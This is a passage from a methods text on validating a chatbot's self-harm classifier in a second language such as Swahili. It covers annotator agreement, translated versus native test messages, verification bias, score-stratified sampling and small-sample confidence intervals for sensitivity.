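Kumar and colleagues used language models to help label the English items for PolyGuard's training and test data, then applied the same safety labels to machine translations in 16 languages. To check the result, they drew 50 items per language, balanced between harmful and harmless. Three bilingual annotators from Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, rated each translation and labelled both it and the English source as harmful or safe.

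The annotators often disagreed. The paper gives an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, although the per-language values in its appendix average about 0.41. On a balanced sample, an alpha of 0.46 means that two annotators gave the same label about 73% of the time. If all annotators made mistakes independently and at the same rate, each would have been right about 84% of the time, and a majority vote of three would have been right about 93% of the time. With an alpha of 0.41, these estimates fall to 82% and 91%. The majority estimates are probably too high, because an unclear policy or a misleading sentence tends to lead several people to the same mistake.

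Agreement between the majority labels of the source and its translation was much higher, with an average alpha of 0.94. On 50 balanced items, that is one or two changed labels per language. Japanese was the exception at 0.76, or about six changed labels. This is good evidence that the translations usually preserved what the annotators saw as harmful in the English text.

They are weaker evidence that speakers of the other language would give the same labels. Each annotator judged both versions of an item, and someone who has just called the English sentence harmful will probably call its translation harmful too. Every annotator also had to be fluent in English or have it as a first or primary language. Of the 191 people, only 10 described themselves as Asian, although the languages included Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Thai. Ethnicity doesn't determine fluency, but many of the annotators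 for these languages were probably second-language speakers. Kumar and colleagues also don't report how often the human majority matched the label the dataset carried over from English. The alpha between source and translation could be 0.94 even if many labels were wrong, as long as they were wrong in both languages.

de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024), in *RTP-LX*, invested much more in each language. They started with about 1,000 English prompts from the forum site Reddit, half of them openly toxic and half likely to lead to a toxic continuation. One professional translator per language then transcreated the prompts, which means rewriting them so that they work in another culture while keeping their intent. In Haitian French, for instance, Toussaint Louverture could replace George Washington. The translators also saw how each original sentence continued, so that they could preserve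 its purpose. The dataset covers 28 languages.

The rewritten prompts still covered topics that Americans discuss on Reddit, so the team added 50 to 100 prompts per language that concerned the local culture, were hard to translate into English and contained no openly toxic words. In Thailand, for example, where criticism of the monarchy can have legal consequences, even a neutral question about the role of a monarch could lead to an answer that offends some readers. A translated English test set would not have included this risk.

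Three professional annotators, none of whom had worked on the transcreation, then labelled the items in each language for eight kinds of harm. They had written guidelines, a trial test and the chance to ask questions. They also received a statement of values, the same for every language, but were to use their own judgement and consult it only when in doubt. Average agreement between pairs of annotators was 0.62 on a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences on a rating scale more than small ones. This figure is not directly comparable with PolyGuard's 0.46, because PolyGuard's annotators chose between only two labels.

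RTP-LX has more natural text and better-prepared labellers than PolyGuard, but its items are less strictly equivalent across languages. The team doesn't know how many prompts the translators adapted to the culture, and an adapted insult may be milder or harsher than the original. If annotators follow the common values closely, their labels are more comparable between languages but may not reflect what local readers find harmful. If annotators follow local norms, a classifier can have the same sensitivity in two languages while enforcing different standards. Either choice is defensible if the company states which one it made when it compares the figures.

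### Separating a hard item from a hard language

Psychologists who translate intelligence tests and questionnaires say that a test has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying ability have the same chance of each score, whatever group they belong to. A single question violates this if equally able people from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly, which is called differential item functioning. For example, a mathematics problem about baseball may be harder for French pupils than for American pupils who are equally good at mathematics.

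Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to chatbot safety. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Their test-takers were 61 configurations of chatbot models, the questions were the MultiJail prompts in ten languages, and a safe response counted as a correct answer. For each chatbot, prompt and language, the model is

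P(safe response) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | the chatbot's general safety |
| δ | the chatbot's gain or loss of safety in this language |
| β | the prompt's difficulty in English |
| γ | the extra difficulty of the language for all prompts |
| τ | the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |
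| α | how sharply the prompt separates safer from less safe chatbots |

With invented values of α = 1, θ = 2 and zero for everything else, the chatbot responds safely 88% of the time. If the language adds a general difficulty of γ = 0.3, the figure falls to 85%. If the prompt also has a language-specific difficulty of τ = 1, it falls to 67%. Comparing success rates alone would show the drop from 88% to 67%, but not that most of it comes from one prompt, which might be mistranslated.

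It is hard to separate γ, a language's general difficulty, from τ, the difficulty specific to a prompt in that language. If all Swahili prompts are harder by the same amount, the language could be harder in general, or each prompt could be harder for its own reasons. Psychologists solve this with anchor items, which they assume work the same way in every group. Zhang and colleagues found no usable anchors with standard selection methods, so they chose the 40 prompts whose difficulty varied least between languages and assumed that most of the other prompts had a τ near zero.

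Under this model, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder in Javanese than in English after allowing for the general difficulty of the language. The figure was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but bad translations were more common among the most extreme values, so checking the outliers is an efficient way to find badly translated prompts, even if most translations are sound.

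The estimates for individual prompts are less certain than they look. When the researchers replaced English with another reference language, the lists of the 100 prompts with the highest τ shared only about 55 entries on average. In simulations where half of all prompts were harder in the same direction, 60% of the chosen anchors were affected, which is worse than choosing at random. The method did much better when the gaps went in both directions, but it can't reliably detect a shift that most prompts share.

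The study measured whether chatbots refused harmful requests, not whether classifiers labelled text correctly. A team could adapt the model by treating labellers as the test-takers and a "harmful" label as the answer. A large τ would then mark a message that people label differently in Swahili than their general strictness would predict. But if Swahili labellers are more lenient about everything, γ absorbs the whole difference, and the team can't tell whether the labellers are lenient or the messages mild. Zhang and colleagues also had far more data, with up to 610 responses per prompt in each language, while a validation usually has one to three labels per message. For a small project, the useful part is the idea of anchors, which are shared items that link the two teams of labellers.

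### Checks that a small project can afford

The company can create that link with about 40 messages in both English and Swahili and two groups of bilingual labellers. One group labels the first 20 messages in English and the rest in Swahili, while the other group does the reverse. No labeller sees both versions of a message, which avoids the main weakness of the PolyGuard check. If both groups mark more messages as harmful in English than in Swahili, the wording or the translated policy is probably the cause, because the same people worked in both languages.

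Bilingual people may not be typical of either language's speakers, so the regular English and Swahili teams should label the shared messages too. Suppose the bilingual labellers mark 20 Swahili messages as harmful and the regular Swahili team marks only 14 of them. The company then has to compare how the teams read the policy before it compares the classifier's scores. With so few messages, this check can reveal only large differences.

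Collecting several labels per message shows how consistent each team is. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* recommends repeated readings of the same cases in medical studies where both the test and the reference depend on expert interpretation, because these provide the kappa needed for a correction. Agreement within a team does not prove accuracy, though. Three Swahili labellers who learned the policy from the same faulty translation will agree with each other and still be wrong. Vij and colleagues recommend a diverse group of labellers, cross-checks and blind testing. At a minimum, labellers should give their own verdict before seeing the classifier's or their colleagues'.

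Adjudication, in which an experienced person settles disputed labels, can remove many errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) treated a benchmark's published labels as correct, but inspection of the items on which its seven models disagreed most found some whose labels were difficult to settle. Such items are a sensible place to start adjudicating.

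However, adjudicating only the messages on which the labellers and the classifier disagree overestimates sensitivity, because the mistakes they share remain undetected. In the target language with 10% prevalence and independent errors, perfect adjudication of the disagreements would raise apparent sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.92, slightly above the true 0.90. With the correlated errors described above, it would rise to 0.96. The adjudicator should therefore also review a random sample of the messages on which they agreed, without knowing which messages those are.

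Some messages have no right answer under the policy. In the joint exercise, the institutes added a "not applicable" category for edge cases, and Vij and colleagues suggest further categories for off-topic, incomprehensible or mixed-language responses. For a self-harm classifier, an "unclear" label is better than forcing people to guess, but the company has to report how often each team used it. Suppose the Swahili labellers had marked six more messages as unclear, and the classifier had flagged two of them. Leaving out all six keeps sensitivity at 44 out of 50, or 0.88. Counting them as harmful lowers it to 46 out of 56, or 0.82. If the English team had used the label much less often, leaving out the unclear messages would have made the Swahili test easier than the English one.

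## Which items should be labelled in the new language?

Even if every label is correct, a result of 44 flagged out of 50 harmful messages is hard to interpret unless the company says where the messages came from. They could be translations of English test messages, messages that Swahili speakers sent to the chatbot, or examples that staff made up. The same classifier could easily flag 44 of 50 messages from one source and only 35 of 50 from another.

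### Translations and native messages

If the company translates 50 of its harmful English messages into Swahili, it has a paired design, in which every message exists in both languages. As long as the translations are good, a difference in results can't come from the topics or subtlety of the original messages. If the company instead collects 50 new messages from Swahili users, it has an independent design, and the two samples may differ in topic and difficulty as well as in language.

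Pairing also provides information that is missing from the totals. In both cases below, the classifier flags 45 of the 50 messages in English and 44 in Swahili.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in both languages | 43 | 39 |
| Flagged only in English | 2 | 6 |
| Flagged only in Swahili | 1 | 5 |
| Flagged in neither | 4 | 0 |

The discordance rate, the share of messages the classifier gets right in one language and wrong in the other, is 6% in case A and 22% in case B. Case A is better evidence of similar performance because another 50 messages would be less likely to show a large gap. The number of labels a paired test needs also depends heavily on this rate.

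For *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024), Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues built a set that allows such pairing, with 15,000 prompts in each of five European languages. They used several translation systems and discarded any prompt for which no system's output reached a quality threshold. The remaining prompts are those that machines translate well, and they may also be easier for a guard model to classify. Mustafa and Wu describe a more drastic selection in SafetyBench, a Chinese and English benchmark. ChatGPT refused to translate some of its unsafe content and altered some unsafe answers, so the team switched to another translation service. They still had to drop the category of sensitive political topics because the Chinese and English answers diverged.

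Translated items may also resemble the classifier's training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that the multilingual data used to train guard models is largely machine-translated English safety data. Mustafa and Wu put the share at 77% for PolyGuard. A guard model trained this way could do well on machine-translated Swahili but worse on the Swahili that people type.

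Messages from native users avoid this problem and include slang and local harms that no English set contains. Mustafa and Wu report that in IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, chatbots that seemed safe when prompted in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian. A classifier could have the same weakness, and a translated test would not reveal it if the translations were all formal.

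Translations may be more informative than this suggests. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that literal and culturally adapted prompts in the same language have similar internal representations in a language model, and that both are far from those of the English prompts. If this also holds for guard models, literal translations would reveal much of what goes wrong outside English. But the evidence is correlational, and it concerns representations rather than classification errors.

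Translated items can support the claim that the classifier handles the same content about equally well in both languages. They can't show that it protects Swahili users as well as English users, because Swahili users may write about different things and in different ways. Messages originally written in Swahili can support a claim about protection in actual use, but if sensitivity is lower on them, the company can't tell whether the language or the content is the cause.

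A company that wants to claim equal protection and understand any gap needs both translated and native messages. de Wynter and colleagues used RTP-LX this way, comparing languages with the transcreated prompts and testing local sensitivities with the hand-written ones. The company should keep the two sets of results separate. If sensitivity is 0.90 on translations and 0.70 on native messages, the pooled figure is 0.80 only because the company collected equal numbers of each. It is also useful to label native messages by whether the harm is global or local, as the Aya red-teaming dataset does, according to *XL-SafetyBench* (2026). A low score on only the local ones would suggest that the classifier is missing harms because the content is unfamiliar.

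The company can also have the native messages translated into English. If the classifier misses the English versions too, the content is probably hard to classify in any language. This works least well for slang, because a translator who understands a euphemism may replace it with a clearer term.

### When harmful messages are rare

A random sample of native messages is the most representative, but it contains few harmful ones. If 1% of messages are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 includes about ten. The roughly 990 harmless messages are enough to measure specificity well, but the sensitivity estimate is very imprecise because each missed harmful message changes it by ten percentage points. OpenAI's early estimate is that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, the company would have to label about 100,000 random messages to find 50 such messages.

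EU law requires social media platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) calculated how many randomly chosen items a platform must label to estimate the share of harmful content to within a fifth of its true value, with 95% probability. The platform needs 9,508 items if the share is 1% and 95,941 if it is 0.1%. A chatbot with few Swahili users may not receive that many messages.

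### Labelling only what the classifier flags

Labelling only the flagged messages, where harm is far more common, is enough to estimate precision but not recall. For example, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) checked 111 posts that Bluesky had labelled as self-harm and found a precision of 92%. Flagged posts include none of the harmful posts that the classifier missed, so the researchers needed a random sample of all posts on the network to measure recall.

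User reports can reveal some misses. If a classifier has correctly flagged 450 messages and users have reported 50 harmful ones that it missed, its sensitivity is at most 450 / 500, or 0.90. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) derives this upper limit, which holds only if the 450 include every harmful item the platform removed by any route. For self-harm messages to a chatbot, the limit is probably far above the true sensitivity, because a person in crisis is unlikely to report that the classifier missed their message.

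Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Patients with an abnormal screening result usually get a biopsy and patients with a normal result usually don't, so a study of biopsied patients leaves out most of the cases that screening missed. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. For each test result, it takes the share of biopsied patients who have the disease and applies that share to everyone with the same result. Cronin and Vickers illustrate the correction with 500 invented patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008).

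| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among the biopsied | Estimated diseased among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

Among biopsied patients, the scan found 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%. After the correction, it found 67 of 117, or 57%.

The company's Swahili result could contain the same error. Suppose it had 10,000 Swahili messages, of which the classifier flagged 400. The labellers read 100 of the flagged messages and found 44 harmful ones, then read 500 of the 9,600 unflagged messages and found six. The classifier flagged 44 of the 50 harmful messages they found, which gives an uncorrected sensitivity of 0.88. But the full set of flagged messages contains an estimated 400 × 44/100 = 176 harmful ones, and the full set of unflagged messages contains an estimated 9,600 × 6/500 = 115.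 The corrected sensitivity is 176 / 291, or 0.60.

The correction assumes that a message's chance of being labelled depended only on whether the classifier flagged it. If the labellers had picked unflagged messages that looked worrying, they would have found too many misses, and the corrected sensitivity would be too low. If they had skipped messages full of slang, the estimate would probably be too high.

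Even when the assumption holds, the result depends on very few labels. In Cronin and Vickers's example, corrected sensitivity would be 77% with two missed cases among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans, 87% with one and 100% with none. They also discuss a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% after correction, where one missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the same data, can't show this uncertainty when the data contain no missed cases, because the resamples won't contain any either.

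Cronin and Vickers suggest planning such a study with a random sample of people who test negative, large enough to contain several missed cases. In medicine, this means unnecessary biopsies for healthy people, but unflagged messages take only time to label, so a company has little excuse for leaving them all unlabelled.

### Sampling by classifier score

Most unflagged messages are harmless, but some have scores just below the threshold. The company can use its labels more efficiently by dividing messages into bands by score and sampling at random from every band, taking a larger share of the higher bands. It then weights each labelled message by the inverse of its sampling probability. If the company labels a tenth of a band, each labelled message in it counts ten times.

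Suppose there are 20,000 Swahili messages and the classifier flags those with scores of at least 0.5.

| Score | Messages | Labelled | Harmful among the labelled | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 200 | 100 | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 300 | 100 | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 1,500 | 150 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Below 0.2 | 18,000 | 150 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

The classifier caught an estimated 250 of 280 harmful messages, so its estimated sensitivity is 0.89. If the labellers had found one harmful message in the lowest band, it would have counted as 120, and the estimate would have been 250 / 400, or 0.63, a drop of 27 percentage points from changing one label out of 500. About 97% of the variance in the estimated number of harmful messages would then have come from the lowest band.

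Finding no harmful messages in a sample from that band is only mildly reassuring. If 2% of the band's messages were harmful, it would hold 360 harmful messages, and sensitivity would be about 0.39. A random sample of 150 would still contain no harmful messages about 5% of the time.

*Agile Modeling* (2023), which concerns image classifiers, avoids such large weights by not weighting the results. Unweighted figures are stable and can be reasonable for comparing several classifiers on the same images, but they don't estimate how much harm a classifier misses in live traffic. In the table above, unweighted sensitivity would be 110 / 113, or 0.97, and one harmful message in the lowest band would lower it only to 0.96.

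A better remedy is to put more labels where they reduce the uncertainty most. Wei and colleagues describe a standard rule that makes each band's number of labels proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. They estimate the standard deviations from a small pilot sample, adding one imaginary harmful and one imaginary harmless item to each band so that a band in which the pilot found no harm still gets labels. If the table above were the pilot, a further study with 500 labels would put about 380 in the lowest band and 21 in the highest. It would still label a larger share of the items in the highest band, 11% compared with 2% in the lowest.

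How much labelling this saves depends on how well the score separates harmful from harmless messages. In a simulation for *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), taking 60 items from each of ten score bands instead of sampling at random reduced the spread of recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. Wei and colleagues estimated savings of 15% to 42% for personal attacks in six Reddit communities, but each community still needed about 1,000 to 5,000 labels. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) points out that existing methods assume hundreds or thousands of labels, so a company with 50 can't use them to make up for the rarity of harmful messages.

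Wei and colleagues also explain that a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, since people supply the labels. The score may be poor in Swahili. If the classifier doesn't recognise a common euphemism, for example, messages that contain it end up in the lowest band, where they reduce precision most. The company could ask Swahili-speaking counsellors for a list of such expressions and put low-scoring messages that contain them in a separate band. The estimate remains valid as long as the company defines the bands before labelling and samples at random within each.

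### Balanced and hand-picked sets

Because harmful messages are rare, many test sets are built to include as many harmful items as harmless ones. Any distortion in sensitivity or specificity usually comes from how the team found the harmful items, not from the balance itself. Searching with the classifier under test finds only messages it already flags, and searching for known toxic words misses harmful messages that don't contain them. De Wynter and colleagues tried a human-translated list of toxic words on the toxic prompts in RTP-LX, and it matched only 24% of them on average, from 10% in Japanese to 46% in Thai.

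RTP-LX also has a selection problem. Its original English prompts were the ones that Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, scored highest among those that met the team's criteria. Such prompts may be easier for other classifiers to detect than randomly selected toxic ones. The harmless items are probably easy too, because the translators had to write completions that would score as low as possible for every kind of harm. Llama Guard flagged almost none of these, but that doesn't show how it would treat a borderline case. A fair test of a self-harm classifier's specificity needs harmless messages about grief, medication and sad song lyrics as well as recipes and homework.

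Hand-picked examples are still useful for finding particular weaknesses. If staff write 20 messages with Swahili euphemisms and the classifier misses 15, the company has found something to fix. But the 20 messages aren't a representative sample, so catching 5 of them doesn't give an estimate of the classifier's sensitivity in use.

### Keeping the test messages fresh and independent

The company should not choose a threshold, a policy wording or a model using the same messages that it uses to report performance, because the chosen option's score will tend to be too high. Suppose it tries ten wordings of a Swahili policy on 50 harmful messages, and each wording has a true sensitivity of 0.85. If the wordings' errors are independent, the best-scoring one will flag about 46 of the 50 on average, an apparent sensitivity of 0.92. In practice, the wordings would share many errors, so the exaggeration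 would be smaller.

With only 50 harmful messages, the company can hardly spare any for tuning. It could keep the English threshold and use all 50 for testing, or tune on translations and test on native messages. If it tunes on an English message, the Swahili translation can't count as a new test message, because both have the same content. Public test sets pose a similar risk, since a developer may have trained on them without the company knowing. De Wynter and colleagues password-protected RTP-LX partly to prevent this.

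Messages can also be too similar to each other. If ten of the 50 harmful messages come from one user who always uses the same euphemism, the classifier will probably catch or miss all ten. The same happens when staff fill one template with ten names. A sample of 50 with such groups contains less information than 50 unrelated messages, and an interval that ignores this will be too narrow. AraSafe, an Arabic benchmark that Mustafa and Wu review, has 12,000 prompts from 110 people, two-thirds of them from Egypt. Its size is therefore weak evidence that it covers Arabic speakers elsewhere well.

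Translators can introduce the same dependence. RTP-LX had one transcreator per language, so a classifier's low score in a language could reflect that person's style as well as the language. Splitting the work between two translators would let the company check for this. For native messages, the simplest solution is to use one message per user. If that leaves too few, the company should record who wrote each message and put all messages from the same user or template in the same set, either tuning or test.

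## What can 20, 50 or 100 labels show about one language?

Even with correct labels and a random sample of messages, luck affects the result. Suppose the classifier's true sensitivity in Swahili is 0.88 and the company repeatedly draws random samples of 50 harmful messages. In about 95% of these samples, the classifier will flag between 40 and 48 messages, giving a measured sensitivity between 0.80 and 0.96.

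The company has only one set, so it has to work backwards from the 44 flagged messages to the true sensitivities that could plausibly have produced them, usually with a confidence interval. A method for 95% confidence intervals should give a range that contains the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The actual percentage is the method's coverage. If the coverage is only 80%, the intervals miss the true value four times as often as they should, usually because they are too narrow.

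A confidence interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, not for wrong labels or badly chosen messages. In the earlier examples, each of these problems shifted the sensitivity estimate by more than 20 points.

### Why the usual interval fails

The interval in most introductory textbooks is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the observed share and n is the number of items. It relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. For 44 out of 50, it gives 0.79 to 0.97, which looks reasonable. But the approximation is poor when n is small and p is close to 1, which is where a good classifier's sensitivity should be. For 18 out of 20, the upper limit is 1.03, an impossible value. For 20 out of 20, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00, as if 20 messages had proved that the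 classifier never misses anything.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found both faults in real results from a 20-question tool-use test. The interval can also fail even when it looks normal. Its exact coverage at any true sensitivity is the total probability of the results whose intervals contain that sensitivity.

| Harmful messages | True sensitivity 0.90: usual interval | True sensitivity 0.90: Wilson interval | True sensitivity 0.95: usual interval | True sensitivity 0.95: Wilson interval |
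|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 96% | 64% | 92% |
| 50 | 88% | 97% | 92% | 96% |
| 100 | 93% | 94% | 88% | 97% |

Coverage is only 64% mainly because a classifier with a true sensitivity of 0.95 flags all 20 messages in 36% of samples, which produces a zero-width interval that excludes the true value. More messages don't reliably help, since coverage at the same sensitivity rises to 92% with 50 messages but falls to 88% with 100. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call this behaviour chaotic and warn that the common textbook rules about when the interval is safe can't be trusted. One such rule requires at least five expected successes and five expected failures. Fifty messages with a true sensitivity of 0.90 satisfy it, but coverage is only 88%.

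### Intervals that work for small samples

The usual interval calculates the spread from the observed share, which is why the spread vanishes at 20 out of 20. The Wilson interval instead goes through the possible true values, calculates the spread that each would produce, and keeps those from which the observed share is no more than 1.96 standard errors away. If the true sensitivity were 0.84, for example, the standard error with 20 messages would be 0.082, and a result of 1.00 would be just under two standard errors away. So 0.84 is roughly the lower limit for 20 out of 20. Solving for both limits gives

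[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For the company's 44 out of 50, this is (0.918 ± 0.098) / 1.077, or 0.76 to 0.94.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the sensitivity might be before anyone looks at the data. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand and the classifier flags s of n harmful messages, the updated distribution, or posterior, is

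Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1).

The interval is the middle 95% of this distribution, which spreadsheets and statistical software can calculate directly. The posterior also gives the probability that sensitivity is above or below any chosen value, which a confidence interval can't. For 44 out of 50, the posterior is Beta(45, 7), which gives a 9% probability that sensitivity in Swahili is below 0.80 and a 25% probability that it is above 0.90. These probabilities depend on the prior. A company could use a prior that favours values near its English result, but that would assume part of what it wants to test.

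The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its lower limit is the sensitivity at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the sensitivity at which a result at least as bad would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 20 out of 20, the lower limit solves x²⁰ = 0.025, so it is 0.83. Coverage is at least 95% whatever the true sensitivity. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains that this guarantee makes exact intervals wider than the best approximate ones, or requires a larger sample to make them equally narrow.

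| Harmful messages flagged | Observed sensitivity | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.77 to 1.03 | 0.70 to 0.97 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| 44 of 50 | 0.88 | 0.79 to 0.97 | 0.76 to 0.94 | 0.76 to 0.95 |
| 45 of 50 | 0.90 | 0.82 to 0.98 | 0.79 to 0.96 | 0.78 to 0.97 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
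| 450 of 500 | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.87 to 0.92 |

The Beta intervals equal the Wilson intervals to two decimal places in every row. The choice of method hardly matters with 500 messages, but with 20 it moves the lower limit by seven points or more.

The company's Swahili result is therefore compatible with a classifier that misses anywhere from 6% to 24% of harmful messages. The Swahili interval contains the entire English interval, 0.87 to 0.92, but also extends more than ten points below it. Testing whether the languages differ requires an interval for the difference itself, not a check of whether the two intervals overlap.

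Small samples are better for exposing a bad classifier than for confirming a good one. If a guard model flagged 4 of 20 disguised harmful requests, close to the rate that Zhao and colleagues measured for PolyGuard, the Wilson interval would be 0.08 to 0.42. That would be enough to reject the model for this use. But if a model flagged 18 of 20, we couldn't tell whether it misses one harmful message in 20 or one in four.

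### How the methods compare in simulations

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data, for which they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each, they generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They calculated intervals for every set and counted how many contained the true accuracy. They repeated the experiment five times.

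With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval missed the true value 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Both it and bootstrap intervals did worse with fewer questions. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to 95% coverage at all sizes, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. It accepts that the usual interval works with thousands of items, but declines to give an exact size at which it becomes safe. There is little reason to look for that size, since the recommended intervals are just as easy to calculate and no worse on large samples.

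The 92.5% is an average over accuracies from 0 to 1, so it understates the problem for good classifiers. At a true sensitivity of 0.95, the exact figure for 100 messages is 88%. The design also favours the Beta interval, because the interval's prior matches the distribution from which the accuracies were drawn. When the researchers used other distributions, the Beta intervals were sometimes too wide in small samples, but this improved quickly with more data.

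Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reached similar conclusions using 12 fixed success rates, half of them at least 0.90 or at most 0.05. Coverage of the usual interval rose from 69% with 15 items to 91% with 100, and the standard bootstrap did no better. The Wilson interval's average coverage stayed between 94.6% and 96%, and its lowest coverage for any combination of success rate and sample size was 90.8%. Coverage of the Clopper-Pearson interval never fell below 95%, but the interval was about 10% wider than Wilson's. In samples from real benchmark results, the usual interval had higher coverage, 85% with 15 items and 95% with 100, so its shortfall in coverage depends heavily on how extreme the success rates are.

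For one language, the Wilson interval is a good default. Clopper-Pearson is the better choice if a regulator or customer needs a guarantee that coverage is at least 95%.

### When the classifier misses nothing

A perfect result on a small sample is easy to overrate. If the classifier's true miss rate is m, the probability that it misses none of n harmful messages is (1 − m)ⁿ, which is 5% when m is approximately 3/n. Statisticians therefore use the "rule of three", which says that after no misses in n messages, the miss rate could still be as high as 3/n. Catching all 50 harmful messages in a sample supports a sensitivity of at least 0.94, and catching all 100 supports at least 0.97.

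Medical researchers often use the rule when no patient in a trial had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. For 20 out of 20, the rule gives a lower limit of 0.85, and the exact calculation gives 0.86. Both are higher than the Clopper-Pearson limit of 0.83 because both put the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while a two-sided interval allows 2.5% on each.

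The same paper advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects before trusting a report of zero side effects. For a classifier, the equivalent question is whether the labellers could have overlooked the same harmful messages it missed.

The rule also applies to part of a sample. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* mentions age and gender groups in drug trials. If only ten of 100 harmful Swahili messages contain slang and the classifier catches all 100, its sensitivity on messages with slang could still be as low as 0.74 by the exact calculation.

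### Which labels count

In these formulas, n is the measure's denominator, which is often much smaller than the number of labels. For sensitivity, n is the number of harmful items.

Suppose the company labels 100 random messages, five of which are harmful. The classifier flags all five and gives the right verdict on 91 messages overall. The Wilson interval for accuracy is 0.84 to 0.95, but the interval for sensitivity is 0.57 to 1.00. The company could truthfully say that it validated the classifier on 100 Swahili messages, but its estimate of missed harm would come from only five of them. A company that reports sensitivity should therefore say how many harmful messages the sample contained and how many the classifier flagged, such as "44 of 50", rather than give only a percentage and the size of the test set.

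Labels in other languages don't increase the sample size for a separate estimate in one language. A test with 50 harmful items in each of 16 languages has 800 harmful items, but its separate estimate for Swahili uses only 50. Bowyer and colleagues make the same point about large benchmarks made up of many small tasks, each of which needs its own interval. Statistical models that share information across languages can sometimes narrow the interval for one language, but only with additional assumptions.

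The formulas also assume that every harmful message counts equally. They don't apply to the weighted estimates from samples drawn by classifier score.

### Intervals for F1

F1 is not a simple share of items, so the Wilson formula doesn't work for it. Bowyer and colleagues treat the four cells of the classifier's results (true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives) as one random draw with four possible outcomes. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the four shares is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes:

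Dirichlet(TP + 1, FP + 1, FN + 1, TN + 1).

A computer draws a few thousand sets of shares from this distribution and calculates F1 for each. The interval spans the middle 95% of these values. In the paper's simulations, these intervals had coverage close to the intended level, while bootstrap intervals were too narrow.

Suppose the Swahili classifier flags 44 of 50 harmful messages and wrongly flags 5 of 50 harmless ones. F1 is 0.89, with a Bayesian interval of 0.80 to 0.93. This is slightly wider than the Wilson interval for 90 out of 100 and narrower than the one for 45 out of 50. The Bayesian method treats the proportion of harmful messages as random, so if the company decided in advance to use 50 of each kind, it should instead draw sensitivity and specificity from separate Beta distributions and calculate F1 from those.

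### Repeated and related labels

All these intervals assume that the results are independent. Suppose ten people label each of 20 messages, and the classifier's verdict matches 180 of the 200 labels. Treating these as 200 independent results gives a Wilson interval of 0.85 to 0.93. But if the classifier misjudges a message, it will probably disagree with most of that message's ten labels, so the ten results for a message tend to be right or wrong together.

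The loss of information depends on the number of results per item, m, and the correlation between two results from the same item, ρ. If each result has variance v, the sum of m independent results has variance m × v. Correlation adds a covariance of ρ × v for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance becomes

m × v × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of results by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent results that would be equally informative. With ten labels per message and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so 200 labels have an effective sample size of about 200 / 5.5 = 36. The Wilson interval for 36 results is roughly 0.76 to 0.96, more than twice as wide as the interval for 200.

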